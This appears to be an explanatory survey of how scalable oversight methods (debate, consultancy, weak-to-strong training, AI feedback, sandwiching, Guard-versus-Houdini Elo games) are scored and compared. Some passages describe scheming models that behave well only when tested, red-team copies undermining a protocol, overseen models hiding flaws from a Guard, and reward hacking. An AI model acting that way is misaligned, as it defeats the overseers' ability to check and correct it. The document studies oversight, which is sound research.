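# Proposals for a common scale across scalable oversight methods

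## Why results from different oversight methods cannot be compared directly

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. Developers have mostly steered language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could reliably tell whether that code is safe to run or does what the user asked, so a rating would record little more than how good the code looks.

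The overseer is the weaker party, which judges or trains a stronger model, called the overseen system. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which the overseer gets help and then gives a verdict or a training signal. Many experiments use a small model instead of a person as the overseer because models are cheap and quick.

Researchers have several oversight methods and a fair amount of evidence on some of them, but no agreed way to compare that evidence. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) wrote in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the field had no systematic framework for comparing protocols, and that experiments on debate, the best-known protocol, did not carry over to the others. The first problem is that results for different methods are reported in different units.

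### The methods and what their researchers report

In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, who picks one. The idea dates from 2018 and rests on the hope that a debater has reason to tell the truth if it expects its opponent to expose a lie. In consultancy, there is no opponent. One strong model argues for an answer, and the judge may ask it questions. Debate researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline, though *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that much ordinary AI use has the same structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

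The usual measure for both is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) applied it to nine sets of two-answer questions, where earlier work had relied on a single reading-comprehension task. In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5, then a strong Google model, wrote the arguments. The judges were three weaker models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0) and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. On some tasks, only the debaters could read the article containing the answer. On the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, debaters and judges saw the same material.

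Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When they compared debate with a judge answering alone, the result depended on the task. Debate helped most of the judges when they could not see the article. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate than without one, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. The researchers thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline. They also did not train any models, but prompted existing ones to argue and counted the judges' verdicts.

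In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. There are no arguments and no judge. They hope the strong model already knows enough about the task to do better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried this on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles and the data for ChatGPT's reward model (the model that scores answers during training). They measured the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels, and reported the share of it that the student closed, which they call the performance gap recovered. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically closed about half the gap. Changing the training objective raised that to nearly 80%, but none of their methods worked consistently in all three settings.

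AI feedback works like RLHF, except that a model replaces the human rater. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies using these principles, and the researchers then trained a model on the rewritten versions. This new model produced pairs of replies, and a feedback model judged which reply in each pair was less harmful, using a principle drawn at random. They trained a preference model on these judgments and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. People still supplied the ratings for helpfulness.

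Bai and colleagues tested whether this had worked by having crowdworkers hold conversations in which they chose between replies from two different models at each step. They used 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness to compute Elo ratings. These ratings, also used in chess, are fitted to wins and losses so that the difference between two ratings gives a win probability. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were rated less harmful than those trained with human feedback.

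These ratings are easy to misread in a discussion of oversight because they rank finished models by how much people like their replies. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Elo to rate contests between an overseer and the system it oversees. Kenton and colleagues used it to rate debaters by how often each persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues also set the constant in the formula to 500, where chess uses 400, so a side that wins 60% of the time leads by about 88 points on their scale and about 70 on the chess scale.

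### Three results and no ranking

Suppose three teams announce results in the same week. The numbers here are invented.

| Result | What the team scored | What the number is relative to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate: the judge is right 75% of the time | The overseer's verdicts | Guessing, or the same judge without a debate |
| Weak-to-strong training: the student recovers half the gap | A trained model's answers | The weak teacher below, a strong model with correct labels above |
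| AI feedback: raters prefer the model 60% of the time | People's choices between two replies | One rival model, with 50% as a tie |

Converting these results to a single scale does not make them comparable, because their starting points and upper limits differ. With two answers to choose from, guessing gives 50%, so a judge who scores 75% after a debate is halfway from guessing to perfect accuracy. The student also covers half of a range, but its range runs from the performance of a teacher that already knows something to the best that the strong model can do. Measuring the debate from the judge's own unaided score changes the result again. If the judge scores 70% alone, the debate has supplied 5 of the 30 missing points, or one sixth. If the judge scores 80% alone, the debate has made the judge less accurate. The 60% is a preference rate against one rival, so even a score of 100% would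 show only that raters always preferred the model to that rival.

What a score means depends on the task as much as on the baseline. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had judges approve or reject a strong model's solutions to programming problems. One of their strong models solves about 74% of the problems unaided, so a judge who approved everything unread would be right about 74% of the time, and a judge at 75% would barely improve on that. For this reason they report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and on incorrect solutions. The student's score of one half also depends on the task, because a student is halfway between the two marks whether it scores 70% between 60% and 80% or 90% between 88% and 92%.

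Preference scores can change with the instructions given to raters. In earlier work by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers picked the more harmless reply, which favoured models that dodged the question. For the 2022 tests, the researchers told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The difference in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than before. The researchers attribute this to the new instructions, though they had also changed their supplier of workers.

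The methods' results also measure different things. Judge accuracy describes the overseer, and a team can measure it without training anything. Weak-to-strong training and AI feedback produce a changed model, so their results describe that model. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that experiments had shown supervisors reaching higher accuracy, while the goal is to train more accurate models. A more accurate judge should give a better training signal, but a team must measure separately how much the trained model improves.

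Researchers have begun to compare oversight methods head to head. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) relative to a standard AI-feedback baseline. A head-to-head comparison needs no common scale because researchers can give both methods the same test. But the result applies only to that pair of methods in that setting, and comparing another pair requires a new experiment.

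Debate results are hard to compare even with one another. Elasky and colleagues decline to reconcile theirs fully with earlier ones because the protocols, tasks and judges differ too much. Their consultant defends its own answer, because they consider a consultant made to argue for something it would not endorse artificially easy to beat. Carro and colleagues measure change from what the judge believed before the debate, and they arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Their human judges' accuracy rose 16 points, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the starting accuracy was below chance partly because of how the experimenters set up the study.

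### Sandwiching

Much of this work shares an experimental idea that Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, named sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model under some protocol, and the experts come in only at the end to check how close the non-experts came to expert performance. For instance, non-clinicians might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. They are in the same position as everyone would be with a system better than all human experts, except that experts can still check the answers.

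Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used four-option exam questions from many subjects. The other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read it all. The protocol was simple. Participants asked the model whatever they liked and then chose an answer.

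| Accuracy (%) | Exam questions | Timed reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Compared with the scores in the first row, help from the model added 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the reading. From the third row alone, the protocol appears to have worked equally well on both tasks. Sandwiching adds context to a bare accuracy score by placing it between a floor (the score without the method) and an upper reference.

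The unaided baseline depends on who counts as a non-expert. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task and excluded one from each group, because that person did far better alone than the others and also beat the model. With everyone included, the unaided average would have been about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the reading. The exclusion was reasonable, since sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but it lowered the baseline by five to eight percentage points. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer of a superhuman system would have. Participants sometimes accepted false claims from the model and were highly confident in the wrong answer.

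Later experiments kept the sandwich structure but replaced the people in it. Kenton and colleagues describe their design as a simplified sandwich, with a weak model at the bottom and an answer key at the top. Burns and colleagues note that their design is similar, with a weak and a strong model in place of weak and strong humans. The preference ratings in *Constitutional AI* do not fit this structure, because no expert checked whether the reply the crowdworkers preferred was in fact better. AI feedback can still be checked, and Bai and colleagues also tested how often models picked the better of two replies on 438 comparisons with a known answer, which is close to judge accuracy.

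Sandwiching also needs people who are better at the task than the model, because their performance is the reference to measure against. Once a model is better than every human, no such reference remains. Cotra raised this problem and was unsure of the answer, but expected that techniques that had worked for people at several skill levels would probably keep working when models moved slightly past the best humans.

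### What a common scale must supply

A common scale would need an agreed baseline for what the overseer or the model would have scored without the method. Studies have used different baselines, including guessing, the judge alone, the judge's earlier belief, and a consultant assigned to argue one side. The same method can look good against one baseline and useless against another.

A common scale would also need a unit. A five-point gain in judge accuracy removes a tenth of the remaining errors if it starts from 50%, but half of them if it starts from 90%. Differences in Elo points have a definite meaning as odds of winning, once researchers agree on the constant that converts points to odds and on which players compete against each other.

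Any score needs to be reported with the capability gap, because the same protocol can help one overseer and hurt another. Carro and colleagues had one model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue both sides before a range of judges. In runs that gave the model judges no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop just short of statistical significance). Averaging the two results would hide this difference. Researchers also disagree on what the gap consists of. Some hide an article from the judge, some pick a smaller model, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave the stronger side a calculator.

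The hardest requirement for a common scale is that a score mean the same thing on different tasks. In 2024 tests, debate's advantage over a judge working alone shrank or vanished when there was no article hidden from the judge, so results on reading comprehension were a poor guide to results on mathematics. Most of the evidence comes from questions with an answer key, because researchers need one to compute judge accuracy. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles because a program can check the solutions, and they leave open whether their findings extend to tasks that a program can't check, such as creative writing or designing experiments.

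## Scoring every method by the share of the gap it closes

One way to supply both a baseline and a unit is to fix two scores for each task, a floor without the method and a ceiling with correct supervision, and report the share of the gap between them that the method closes. Researchers on weak-to-strong training already use such a measure, called performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues introduced it in December 2023 and suggested that the same set-up could also compare scalable oversight methods.

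### How to compute it

Researchers need a task with known answers, a weak model and a strong one. They then take three measurements.

1. They fine-tune the weak model (train it further) on correct answers and test it. Its score is the floor. This model then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tune the strong model on those flawed labels and test it against the correct answers. This is the score with the method.
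3. They fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, which is meant to represent everything the strong model knows about the task.

The formula is:

PGR = (score with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling model despite training on flawed labels. The PGR has no upper or lower limit. It is negative when the student does worse than its teacher and above 1 when the student beats the ceiling model.

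On a single task, PGR ranks methods the same way accuracy does, because researchers subtract the same floor from every score and divide by the same gap. It only makes a difference when they compare or average results across tasks or model pairs.

### The case for applying it to every method

Oversight aims to get a strong system to perform as well as it would if its supervisor could always tell right from wrong. That performance is the ceiling, and the overseer's performance alone is the floor. PGR is therefore the share of the loss from weak supervision that a method recovers. It applies to debate as well as to weak-to-strong training, because calculating it takes only three scores on the same test, however the method produced its result.

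Accuracy alone can hide what share of the gap a method closes. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on science questions with two different teachers. The student reached 77.9% with GPT-2, which scored 64.7%, and 88.1% with a better teacher, which scored 83.8%. Most of that ten-point difference came from the teacher. The ceiling was 93.4% in both cases, so the PGRs are 46% and 45%, and the training method did about equally well each time.

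PGR is also practical because it works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key, and it requires no human participants. Researchers can therefore measure how PGR changes as the gap between the overseer and the overseen system widens, which is the trend they most need to know about.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times the compute of the smallest. They turned the 22 language benchmarks into binary classification tasks. The models also had to produce the best first move in chess puzzles and predict which reply a person had preferred in the reward-model data.

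The language tasks gave the best results. Even with very weak teachers and much larger students, plain training on the teacher's labels recovered more than 20% of the gap, and PGR rose with the size of the student. In chess, PGR fell as the student grew larger relative to a given teacher. It could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. On the reward-model data, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, which was discouraging because developers use reward models to train assistants.

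For the language tasks, the researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. This confidence loss produced the recovery of nearly 80% on those tasks, up from a median of about 25% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. In chess, they passed the labels up a chain of models of increasing size, which helped the largest students most. The chain helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the reward-model data.

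As a remedy for the reward-model data, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, with no information about which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. The extra training also improves a model trained on correct labels, so they gave it to the ceiling model too. If they had kept the old ceiling, part of a general improvement would have counted as better supervision.

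Later results with the confidence loss were mixed. When Lang and colleagues applied it to yes/no reading questions with GPT-2 as the teacher, the student scored 62.2%, below the teacher's 64.9%, giving a PGR of −11%. With the better teacher, the same loss gave a PGR of 33%, against 18% for plain training.

### One research direction, two tests

In the same month as the first PGR results, Ansh Radhakrishnan argued in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single research direction, because both deal with labels that developers cannot fully trust. Oversight protocols such as debate are meant to strengthen the supervision, while weak-to-strong training is meant to make the strong model learn the right thing from weak supervision. Radhakrishnan recommended that researchers mix the two freely and compare work on either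 one with baselines that use the other.

In one of the post's examples of a mixture, a person chooses between two replies from a model, perhaps after using an oversight technique such as asking the model to criticise both. The person also records how confident they are in their choice, and the developers train a reward model either on only the confident choices or on all of them with a confidence loss like the one above. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) similarly connects the two fields, describing scalable oversight as an approach to weak-to-strong generalisation in which the weak party supplies the strong model's reward.

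Radhakrishnan proposed evaluating all these techniques the same way, but under two assumptions. A scheming model deliberately works against its overseers, for instance by behaving well only when it thinks they are testing it.

If the model is not scheming, the test is a sandwiching experiment with almost no restrictions. The experimenters choose a domain with true answers, withhold those answers, and use any technique to get the best performance. A weaker model can stand in for the human, and the experimenters may train it for that role on some true labels from the same kind of data. No other model may train on such labels, because a team that trained its strong model on them would be measuring the ceiling. The post gives no formula for the score, but Burns and colleagues measured PGR under these conditions.

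To cover the case where the model is scheming, a red team prepares copies of the strong model that try to undermine the protocol as damagingly as they can. The blue team, which designed the protocol, must show that performance holds up when it uses these copies. The idea comes from AI control, a research area that tests safety measures on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them.

Radhakrishnan had doubts about this test, mostly because it may be unfair to weak-to-strong techniques. Some of these techniques analyse a model's internal workings. To challenge them, the red team would need permission to shape those internals, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do. The techniques would then look much less robust than they are. Control evaluations also assume that researchers have learned little about how training shapes a model and how it generalises, whereas weak-to-strong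 research is largely an attempt to learn this. Radhakrishnan did not see how to become confident that weak-to-strong techniques would work on a scheming model, but did not think this was a fatal problem.

The proposal therefore produces two results for each technique, and developers must decide how much weight to give each. A high PGR in the test without scheming is evidence about an honest but poorly supervised model. It gives little reason to expect a similar score from a model that is trying to mislead its overseer.

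The post also described a practical obstacle to a shared experiment. A debate overseer has to follow instructions and understand arguments, which only fairly strong models could do in 2023. Researchers on weak-to-strong training wanted a wide capability gap, so they used teachers at about the level of GPT-2, which could not take part in a debate. Radhakrishnan accepted that the two approaches would need somewhat different settings for a while.

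Scoring also requires known true answers. Radhakrishnan suggested looking for domains where people can check answers and that are about as hard as the domains where they cannot. The post's example is the design of secure cryptography protocols, which may be no easier than safety research but has been studied far more. Developers could run sandwiching tests in such a domain on the exact models they plan to deploy. However, Radhakrishnan warns that a scheming model could probably recognise the domain and behave well only there.

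### Putting a debate on the scale

Suppose a judge answers 60% of questions correctly alone and 75% after a debate, and the ceiling is 90%. The debate closes 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

The 60% and the 75% are ordinary measurements of judge accuracy, but the 90% needs a justification. In weak-to-strong training, the ceiling comes from a training run on correct labels. A debate experiment has no such run, so the researchers have to choose a substitute. They might use the debating model's accuracy when it answers directly, the scores of human experts, or, if the debaters have an article that the judge cannot see, the judge's accuracy after reading it. Whatever they choose, calling 90% the ceiling assumes that even ideal help could not have got the judge past it, perhaps because the debaters don't know the remaining answers or because the answer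 key contains mistakes. The last ten points therefore don't count against the debate.

The choice of ceiling changes the PGR considerably. If the debating model is right 85% of the time, the PGR is 0.6 when researchers use that accuracy as the ceiling and 0.375 when they use a perfect score.

Even if researchers agreed on a ceiling, some methods would still be scored by testing a judge and others by testing a trained model. To make the scores comparable, researchers can train one strong model on labels from an overseer helped by a debate and another on labels from the same overseer without help, then test both models.

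### Debate inside weak-to-strong training

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of experiment on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The teacher, a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model, judged whether answers were correct, and a 7-billion-parameter student trained on its judgments. Without help, the teacher was right 67.6% of the time and the student 82.6%. When an untrained copy of the larger model supplied background facts for each question, the teacher improved to 74.9% and the student to 84.8%. Three rounds of debate between two copies left the teacher at 66.7% and the student at 82.2%, slightly worse than with no help. Sang and colleagues suspected that the debaters were poor at following instructions and that the small teacher got lost in the long arguments. They also thought debate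 might not suit questions with definite factual answers.

They report no PGR, and they give no result for a student trained on correct labels, so readers can't calculate one. An assumed ceiling can still show how much the PGR depends on the definition of the floor. If the ceiling were 93%, close to what Lang and colleagues found for a larger model on SciQ, and the floor were the unaided teacher's score, the PGR would be 59% without help, 68% with the background facts and 57% with debate. If the floor were instead the teacher's score with the background facts, the PGR for that method would be only 55%. The method produced the best student, but it would then appear worse than no help because it also raised the floor. To credit a method for improving the teacher, researchers have to keep the floor at the unaided score.

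*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) does report PGR, and it correctly uses a 7-billion-parameter weak model trained without debates as the floor. To test debate, the researchers had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debate each answer for three turns. They then trained weak models of the same 7-billion-parameter size on examples with the transcripts attached, using correct labels. Four of these weak models, each with transcripts from different debates, labelled new examples, and a 14-billion-parameter student trained on their average prediction.

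The researchers also tried consultancy and market-making in place of debate. In their version of market-making, a single strong model argues for whichever answer the weak model did not choose.

| PGR (%) | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain weak-to-strong training | 44.1 | 51.3 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
| With consultancy | 44.1 | 46.2 | 34.8 | 25.0 |
| With market-making | 47.1 | 41.0 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
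| With debate, one weak model | 50.0 | 56.4 | 39.1 | 35.0 |
| With debate, four weak models | 76.5 | 69.2 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| Floor and ceiling (accuracy, %) | 90.0 to 93.4 | 86.0 to 89.9 | 87.5 to 89.8 | 48.8 to 50.8 |

This is close to what supporters of a common scale want, because it measures three oversight protocols and plain weak-to-strong training from the same floor to the same ceiling. Consultancy and market-making sometimes did worse than no help, while debate with four weak models scored highest on every dataset. Most of its gain came from combining weak models that had seen different debates. With a single weak model, debate added six points of PGR on SciQ and nothing on AnthropicHH, a dataset of human preferences between replies. Four models that had all seen the same debates reached only 52.9% on SciQ.

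The last row is a reason for caution about the size of these effects. On SciQ the gap is only 3.4 points, so a lead of 32 points in PGR over plain training amounts to 1.1 points of accuracy, and small errors in measuring accuracy become large errors in PGR. On AnthropicHH, even the ceiling model was right only 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, so recovering 70% of that gap is almost no evidence about oversight.

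The gaps were small partly for the reason Radhakrishnan had given. The researchers rejected GPT-2 as the weak model because it could not work with a stronger model's arguments, and instead chose an overseer half the size of the model it supervised.

### Other floors and other ceilings

Measuring against a reference score has since spread to tasks without simple right answers, where the floor and the ceiling can mean something different. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who want a model to build a website but lack the expertise to specify it. It defines the effect of an oversight method as the gap between a model's alignment under non-expert supervision and its alignment under expert supervision. A smaller gap is better, and expert supervision serves as an approximate ceiling. The definition has no floor, so it measures the gap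 that remains but not how much of it the method has already closed.

Their method breaks the project into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user picks or ranks options, or may answer "don't know" or "don't care". A model then writes a requirements document for the site. To score the document, the researchers took requirements from real websites, treated them as what the user wanted, and counted the share that appeared in it. The main tests used 37 cases, with one language model simulating the user and another checking the documents.

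Zhou and colleagues present their results as raw scores and relative gains. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the documents, their method raised the score from 0.359 after ordinary conversation to 0.554, which they describe as a 54% improvement. If the floor is 0.359 and the ceiling is a document that meets every requirement, the method closed 30% of the gap. Google's coding tool scored 0.464 with the same model and no conversation. If that score is the floor, the method closed only 17% of the gap.

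In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a measure they call "safety headroom closed". In this project, part of which took place at Anthropic, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked as automated researchers. They devised ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each safety benchmark, the calculation is:

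Headroom closed = (score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

This is the PGR formula, but with the untrained model as the floor and a perfect score of 1 as the ceiling. A fixed ceiling saves a training run, and researchers cannot adjust it to make a method look better, but a perfect score may be impossible to achieve.

Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each kind of behaviour and combined the scores with a geometric mean. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean would be 40%. A method that made no improvement on one of the benchmarks would score zero overall. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. PGR includes no check of this kind.

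The best methods closed from 26% of the headroom for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) to 96% for reward hacking, with 82% for deception. Chen and colleagues also scored 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on the same scale. These ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck.

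This design has no weak overseer. Chen and colleagues use benchmarks to judge whether a method has worked. They chose these behaviours because benchmarks for them already exist, and they contrast the behaviours with problems such as scalable oversight. Their figures therefore can't be read as PGRs, even though the formula is nearly the same.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. An automated audit then tested the trained model in simulated situations that might provoke bad behaviour. The best data set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72% after Anthropic's full training. If the ceiling is the released model's score instead of a perfect one, the data set closed about 90% of the gap.

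## Rating overseer and overseen as opponents in a game

Researchers can measure PGR for many pairs of models and look for a trend, but they can't use the formula to extend it to future models. To measure the trend directly, Engels and colleagues treat the overseer and the overseen system as opponents in a game, give each an Elo rating, and plot how the ratings change with the models' general capability.

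### Ratings for debaters

Earlier researchers had used Elo ratings to rank debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had strong models argue over questions about stories that the judge could not read. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. The researchers also had debaters compete and rated each by how often it persuaded the judge, whether it was defending the true answer or the false one.

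This kind of rating requires no answer key, so developers could use it to select debaters for persuasiveness even on questions that nobody can answer, where they most need help with oversight. But a more persuasive debater may also be better at defending falsehoods. Khan and colleagues used the answer key to check for this, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In their setting, persuasiveness helped the side with the true answer more than the other side.

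These ratings, like those of Kenton and colleagues, covered only the debaters, so neither team could put the overseer and the overseen system on one scale. Engels and colleagues observed that earlier debate studies had tested only a few models and not explicitly compared different judges. They also rated the judge, and applied the same procedure to three games other than debate.

### One rating for each role

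Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the overseen system the Houdini, after the escape artist. The Guard wins a game if oversight succeeds, for instance when the Guard spots a flaw that the Houdini hid in a program. Otherwise, the Houdini wins.

The researchers ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025 with 14 language models. The weakest was a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and the strongest was the GPT-4o model then available in ChatGPT. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, which made 196 pairings for each game. The researchers ran each pairing repeatedly and recorded the Guard's win rate in a matrix, with a row for each Guard and a column for each Houdini.

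They then fitted two ratings to every model, one for its play as a Guard and one for its play as a Houdini. Each of these is a game rating, meaning an Elo score for one role in one game. If G is the Guard's game rating and H is the Houdini's, the standard Elo formula gives the Guard's chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

When the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. A Guard 200 points behind has a 24% chance. At 400 points behind, the exponent is one, so the chance is 1/11, or about 9%. Each further 400 points divides the Guard's odds by ten.

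The researchers chose the ratings that made the win rates in the matrix most probable. They repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the data to see how much each rating might be off by chance.

Elo ratings work well when some players are simply better than others, and less well when the outcome depends on who plays whom. Suppose Guard A beats Houdini X in 60% of games and Houdini Y in 40%. The Elo formula puts A about 70 points above X and 70 below Y, so Y is about 141 points above X. If Guard B beats X in 75% of games, it is about 191 points above X and therefore 50 above Y. The ratings then predict that B will beat Y in 57% of games, even if the two have never played. But if B beat Y in 90% of games, perhaps because it was good at spotting the trick Y uses most, no set of ratings could match all four results, and the fitted ratings would be a compromise.

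Separate ratings for the two roles are necessary because a model that is good at detecting deception may be poor at deceiving. *Among Us* (2025), a study of the social game of that name, in which impostors hide among the crew, also rates models separately for deceiving and for detecting deception.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every player's rating in a game would leave the predicted win rates unchanged. A Guard rating of 1,200 in one game therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1,200 in another. Across games, researchers can instead compare the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is a given amount more capable than the overseer. This requires a measure of capability that comes from outside the games.

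### How game ratings depend on general capability

Engels and colleagues used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, as this outside measure, or general rating. Visitors compare replies from two models and vote for the better one, and the operators fit Elo-type ratings to the votes. The 14 models' scores ranged from 1103 to 1377. Such scores partly reflect which replies people happen to like, and the researchers accept that they are an imperfect proxy for capability.

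They expected the relationship between general rating and game rating to have three phases. Below some level of capability, a model can't really play. A toddler, in their example, would struggle to make legal moves in chess, and a slightly cleverer toddler would do no better. Above that level, skill at the game improves with general capability. Eventually, a model plays as well as the game allows and further capability doesn't help, which is why two superintelligent players would always draw at tic-tac-toe.

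For a model with general rating g, the Engels and colleagues equation for its game rating E(g) has three parts:

- E(g) = E₁ if g is at or below g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E(g) = E₂ if g is at or above g₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the game ratings on the lower and upper plateaus, and g₁ and g₂ are the general ratings at which the rise begins and ends. The slope of the rise is α = (E₂ − E₁) / (g₂ − g₁). If the game rating climbs from 800 to 1,200 while the general rating goes from 1,150 to 1,350, the slope is 2, so each extra point of general rating adds two points to the game rating. The researchers call the curve a double ReLU because it is the difference between two ReLUs, functions common in neural networks that stay at zero and then rise in a straight line.

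The real relationship may well bend in the middle phase, and the straight line is a deliberate simplification. The models tested may also all fall within one phase, in which case the data can't show where the plateaus are. For each set of ratings, the researchers compared a plain line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau and the full curve. They chose between them with the Akaike information criterion:

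AIC = 2(k − ln L)

In this formula, k is the number of parameters in the curve and L measures how probable the curve makes the data. The curve with the lowest score is preferred. Each extra parameter adds 2 to the score, so a plateau is worth including only if the better fit lowers the score by more than the added parameters raise it. The plain line has two parameters and the full curve has four.

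They tested the idea on Counting-to-21, which they chose because it should produce all three phases. Two players take turns counting up, each saying between one and four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. If the opponent says two numbers, the first player says three, so that each pair of turns adds five. They asked each model to write a program that plays the game, then ran the programs against each other.

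The ratings followed the expected shape. Weak models often broke the rules and had similarly low ratings. Among stronger models, ratings rose roughly in a straight line, then levelled off among the strongest, whose programs reliably used the winning strategy. The upper plateau was higher for the first player, as expected in a game that the first player can always win. A few of the lower-rated models did not fit the curve when they played first, which the researchers attributed to the leaderboard.

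This is good evidence that the three-phase curve can occur, but Counting-to-21 is an easy case. It has a perfect strategy that fits in a few lines of code, so there is a definite limit to how well anyone can play. A game of deception may have no such limit, or present models may be nowhere near it.

### What the slopes mean for oversight

Each game has one curve for Guards and another for Houdinis. Between the plateaus, both are straight lines, and the Guard's lead over a Houdini is easy to calculate. Suppose the Guard has general rating g and the Houdini is more capable by a gap of Δ points. If the lines have intercepts b_G and b_H and slopes m_G and m_H, the lead is:

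G − H = (b_G + m_G × g) − (b_H + m_H × (g + Δ))

Widening the gap by one point lowers the lead by m_H. If both models improve by one point and the gap stays the same, the lead changes by m_G − m_H. Suppose the Guards' slope is 2 and the Houdinis' is 1. When both models gain 100 general points, the Guard gains 200 points in the game and the Houdini gains 100, so oversight becomes easier. If the slopes were swapped, the same general gains would make oversight harder, even though the gap had not changed.

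From this, Engels and colleagues advise designers of oversight protocols to choose a game that favours Guards from the start, with a higher intercept for them. They also recommend that the Guards' line be steep and the Houdinis' line shallow, so that extra capability helps more with detecting deception than with carrying it out.

The slopes describe which side gains more as models improve, which is unusual for a common scale. A judge accuracy of 75% or a recovery of half the performance gap describes only the models that were tested. Two protocols with identical results today can have very different slopes.

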